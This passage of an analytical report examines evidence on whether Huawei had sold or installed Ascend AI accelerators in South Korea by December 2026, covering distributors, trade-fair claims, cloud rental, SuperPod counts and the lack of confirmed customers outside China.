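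Huawei could take private customers from Rebellions and FuriosaAI before private demand for their chips develops. Tom's Hardware called Huawei a competitive threat to the Korean start-ups because of its supply and more extensive software. Neither start-up appears to have responded publicly. A private company looking for cheap inference might compare their cards with the Atlas 350, and Huawei can afford to sell at a loss for longer than they can. But Huawei's campaign also encourages Korean companies to consider leaving Nvidia, and many of those that do will not be able to accept the legal risk of Ascend. KT Cloud, Gabia and Samsung SDS can offer them Korean chips to rent, so they don't have to buy hardware first.

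## What had been sold or installed by December 2026

By early December 2026, no Korean company appears to have said that it had bought, tested or installed an Ascend accelerator, and no news report appears to have named a company that had. Huawei had shown a server in Seoul and said that it was selling.

A large computer system goes through several stages before it does useful work. The table sorts the Korean evidence by stage. Huawei could skip some stages or take them in a different order, but a signed contract is much better evidence of demand than a trade fair stand.

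| Stage | Korean evidence by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Distributors signed | Two, one of them SK Shieldus | ETNews, from industry sources |
| Product shown | Atlas 850E server in Seoul, October 2026 | Korean press at the fair |
| Sales begun | "Selling", 24 November 2026 | Huawei Korea's head |
| Customer trial | None known | |
| Contract | None known; talks with unnamed companies in December 2025 | Korean press |
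| Installation | None known | |
| Daily use | None known | |

### What Huawei showed and said in Seoul

Huawei displayed the Atlas 850E at AI Festa, a trade fair at the COEX centre in Seoul. 박 does not report whether the server was running or had accelerators inside, and exhibitors sometimes show empty cases. Huawei's representative gave an example of the server's use in China, saying that Ruijin Hospital had used it to identify 19 types of cancer and that 90 hospitals were now using it.

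Brandon Wu, Huawei's chief technology officer for the Asia-Pacific region, gave a keynote at the same fair on 7 October. *100조 파라미터 시대…화웨이, 수천개 칩 ‘한 대처럼’ 묶는다* (박, 2026) reports that Wu said Huawei offered both installation on customers' premises and cloud services, and hoped for more technical exchange with Korean customers and partners. The article names no Korean customer.

Wu's technical argument was aimed at much bigger buyers than Huawei is likely to find in Korea. Wu said that 100,000 cards working on a model with 10 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) spend only 44 per cent of the time calculating and the rest communicating, and that with 50,000 cards, SuperPods would deliver three times the performance of a conventional system. South Korea's national AI computing centre plans to have 15,000 accelerators by 2028, and a first Ascend customer would probably start with a few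 servers. Small clusters lose less time to communication, so that customer should not expect a threefold gain.

Winston Jiang's answer seven weeks later is the strongest evidence that sales had begun, but it is weak. Jiang was speaking to corporate technology chiefs at a breakfast of the Federation of Korean Information Industries. The Korean word that 방 quotes, "세일즈중", can mean that Huawei was taking orders or only that its staff were pitching to customers. Jiang gave no date or price and named no customer, although Huawei would want to convince the people in that audience.

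The fourth-quarter target reported by ETNews ran until the end of December, so a formal launch was still possible. But Huawei Korea had been discussing Ascend clusters with Korean companies since at least December 2025, as 남궁 reported at the time, and after almost a year it had no customer willing to be named.

### Purchases that could stay out of the news

A Korean company could have Ascend hardware without outsiders knowing. A private laboratory might buy one Atlas 350 card to measure its speed, or a distributor might lend a customer a server under a confidentiality agreement. The Korean office of a Chinese company could bring in a machine of the type its parent already uses. None of them would have to disclose the hardware, and the American guidance gives them all a reason not to.

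Import statistics would not show such a purchase either. Customs authorities publish trade data by type of goods and country of origin, not by brand, so a few Ascend servers would be indistinguishable from the other computers that South Korea imports from China.

Larger purchases are harder to hide. Public institutions normally advertise their tenders, and a bid with Chinese accelerators would attract attention from lawmakers and journalists. The cabinets of a full 1,024-chip SuperPod weigh about 27 tonnes in total, and the system needs liquid cooling and a large power supply, so builders, electricity suppliers and competing vendors would know about it. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody in South Korea was running a full SuperPod, but weak evidence that nobody was using single cards or servers.

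Huawei would want to announce a Korean customer, but it did not do so at the fair in October or the breakfast in November, which were both good opportunities. Either it had no customer or its customers had asked not to be named.

### Storage, batteries and base stations

Huawei has a substantial business in South Korea. According to Jiang, it has worked there since 2012 and employs about 220 people, 84 per cent of them hired locally, in two offices in Seoul and one in Busan. Its customers include telecoms operators, internet companies, banks, schools and hospitals, among them LG and Samsung companies for storage and Kakao for power equipment. Jiang said Huawei is a main supplier of 5G base stations in Seoul.

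These are a seller's claims about its customers. Jiang gave no quantities and did not say which companies within the LG and Samsung groups use the storage. 방's article also contains at least one obvious error in Huawei's figures. It gives first-half 2026 revenue as 46.78 billion yuan, or $65.5 billion, but the yuan amount is too small by a factor of ten. Any single word or number reported from the event is therefore weak evidence.

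Even if every claim is right, the purchases are weak evidence about demand for Ascend, because storage systems and batteries carry less legal risk than accelerators and are much easier to adopt. A storage system connects to servers through standard interfaces, so a company can replace another brand's system without rewriting its applications. A battery works the same way with any computers. A company that switches to Ascend, however, has to move its AI models to the new hardware and test them.

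The 5G equipment also reflects LG Uplus's choice of Huawei in 2013, which was expensive to reverse. No Korean company is known to be tied to Ascend in that way.

Jiang said Huawei supplies "computing and storage" products to major Korean companies. This does not establish that Huawei sold accelerators there, because its computing business also includes ordinary servers and processors. In the keynote, Wu also promoted a SuperPod built from Kunpeng chips, Huawei's general-purpose processors. Jiang did not say that any of the computing products in Korea contained Ascend chips, and the answer about Ascend at the same event suggests that they did not.

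Through Huawei's existing business, its sales staff already know the people who buy equipment at large Korean companies, and its engineers have access to those companies' data centres. That makes it easier to get a meeting about Ascend, but a team of 220 people who also look after networks, storage, power equipment and consumer devices is small for supporting a new computing platform.

### Renting Ascend chips through Huawei Cloud

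A Korean company could also use Ascend without buying hardware. Zhou Yuefeng, head of Huawei Cloud, announced in September 2026 that its Ascend 950 cluster service would open in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用* (2026) also reports Zhou's claim that inference would be at least 20 per cent more efficient than on the previous generation.

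Huawei kept to the overseas date, as TechNode reported on 1 December. The service runs on clusters of 1,024 cards, the size of a full Atlas 950 SuperPod. Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and restart within 10 minutes of a failure. Both capabilities matter because a fault in one chip can stop all the others during training. These are design figures, and no foreign customer appears to have published results.

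It is not clear whether Korean customers can buy the service. Published accounts of the launch refer to "overseas" customers without listing their countries or the data centres that serve them. Jiang said Huawei has cloud data centres in 34 countries, but the report of his speech does not specify whether South Korea is one of them. A Korean company could find out most simply by asking Huawei Cloud whether a customer registered in Korea can order Ascend 950 capacity, and where the chips are.

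Huawei can serve Korean customers without a data centre in Korea. In November 2026 a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips for foreign customers began operating in a coastal city in southern China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei and several other Chinese companies built it for 1 billion yuan, about $150 million. ServerNews calls it the first "export" cluster, but the chips stay in China and only the results of their calculations leave. ServerNews does not say whether Huawei Cloud's new service uses this cluster.

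This arrangement suits Huawei while its chips are scarce, because it can give foreign customers a share of a machine and sell the rest of the capacity at home. The arrangement is less convenient for a Korean company that handles personal or confidential data, because that data would go to China. South Korea's privacy regulator has already acted against DeepSeek over data transfers. A company could avoid much of this problem by training on public data or testing the service with invented examples.

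Renting could replace a customer trial in Korea. A company that rents several connected chips for a week can find out whether its models run on Ascend before it talks to a distributor. BIS might still regard this as "use" of the chips. Such a trial would create no customs record and need no delivery or building work, so outsiders would learn of it only if the company or Huawei disclosed it. The service had been open to foreigners for less than a week by 5 December, and the absence of a known Korean customer at that point means very little.

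IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten*, a Swiss trade report of 3 December 2026, describes foreign demand for the rented clusters as notable and attributes it to geopolitics and customers' wish to diversify their suppliers. Both motives could apply to Korean companies, but interest in a service comes well before a paid contract.

### Behind the figure of 1,000 SuperPods

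Most of the 1,000 or more SuperPods that Huawei's representative in Seoul mentioned use the older Ascend 910C chip and are not the product Huawei wants to sell in Korea. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes, another word for SuperPods, with that chip. It gives no number for Ascend 950 supernodes, saying only that they had "entered commercial use".

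The representative said the total combined several series, which does not quite match TechNode's account. Earlier figures support TechNode's main point, however. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Huawei had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 SuperPods for over 20 customers by September 2025. Huawei linked its expansion of that series in 2025 to the 910C. The total grew by about 700 over the next year, and the Atlas 950 was not yet in service for most of that time.

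The number of SuperPods is also a poor guide to the number of chips, because SuperPods vary in size. A thousand of the smallest, with 32 chips each, would contain 32,000 chips, less than half the number that one Chinese telecoms operator has reportedly ordered.

That operator is China Mobile. CFi.CN, a Chinese investor-news site, reported on 30 November 2026 that China Mobile had ordered more than 72,000 Ascend cards for 11.7 billion yuan in two rounds of purchasing, and that China Telecom had installed Ascend 950 SuperPods in a pool of about 10,000 cards. The site was summarizing analysts' research and does not say which chips China Mobile ordered, so these figures are weaker evidence than an announcement by either operator.

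As a rough guide to prices, the China Mobile order works out at about 162,500 yuan a card, or $24,000 at the exchange rate ServerNews used, which probably includes servers and other equipment. At that price, the 1 billion yuan spent on the cluster for foreign customers would buy at most about 6,000 cards, and fewer if it also covered the building and other expenses. That is less than a tenth of the number China Mobile ordered.

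박 (2026), in *AI칩 100만개 하나로 묶는다…화웨이, 초대형 컴퓨팅 승부수*, reports that work has started on a much larger system, an Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which is a network of SuperPods with 256,000 cards. The article does not give its location. If the cluster uses the 950DT, it will need the equivalent of four-fifths of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip. Orders of this size leave Huawei's distributors in Korea few chips to sell to new customers.

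### Confirmed customers outside China

Huawei has not published how many of its SuperPods are outside China. Xinhua breaks the total down only by industry, listing the internet, telecoms, finance, education, healthcare, transport and manufacturing. The users named in other reports, such as Ruijin Hospital and China Telecom, are all Chinese. No customer outside China appears to have confirmed installing an Atlas 950 SuperPod, and the number abroad could be zero.

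Huawei has been looking for foreign buyers for some time. It showed the Atlas 950 to an international audience for the first time at the MWC trade fair in March 2026 (TechRadar, *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*, 2026). Three months later it was still only considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to the head of its cloud business there (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). Huawei had denied selling any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

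South Korea is therefore not unusually slow to adopt Ascend. The lack of confirmed customers in other countries suggests that obstacles specific to Korea, such as the memory makers' dependence on American licences, are not the whole explanation. The shortage of chips and the American warning affect Huawei's sales everywhere outside China.

The lack of installations outside China is also a practical problem for a Korean company. Before buying an unfamiliar system, a company usually wants to visit an existing customer and ask how often the machine fails and how quickly the manufacturer repairs it. Huawei can arrange such a visit in China, where its engineers and factories are close by, but it does not seem to have a customer elsewhere who could show how well a SuperPod runs far from them.
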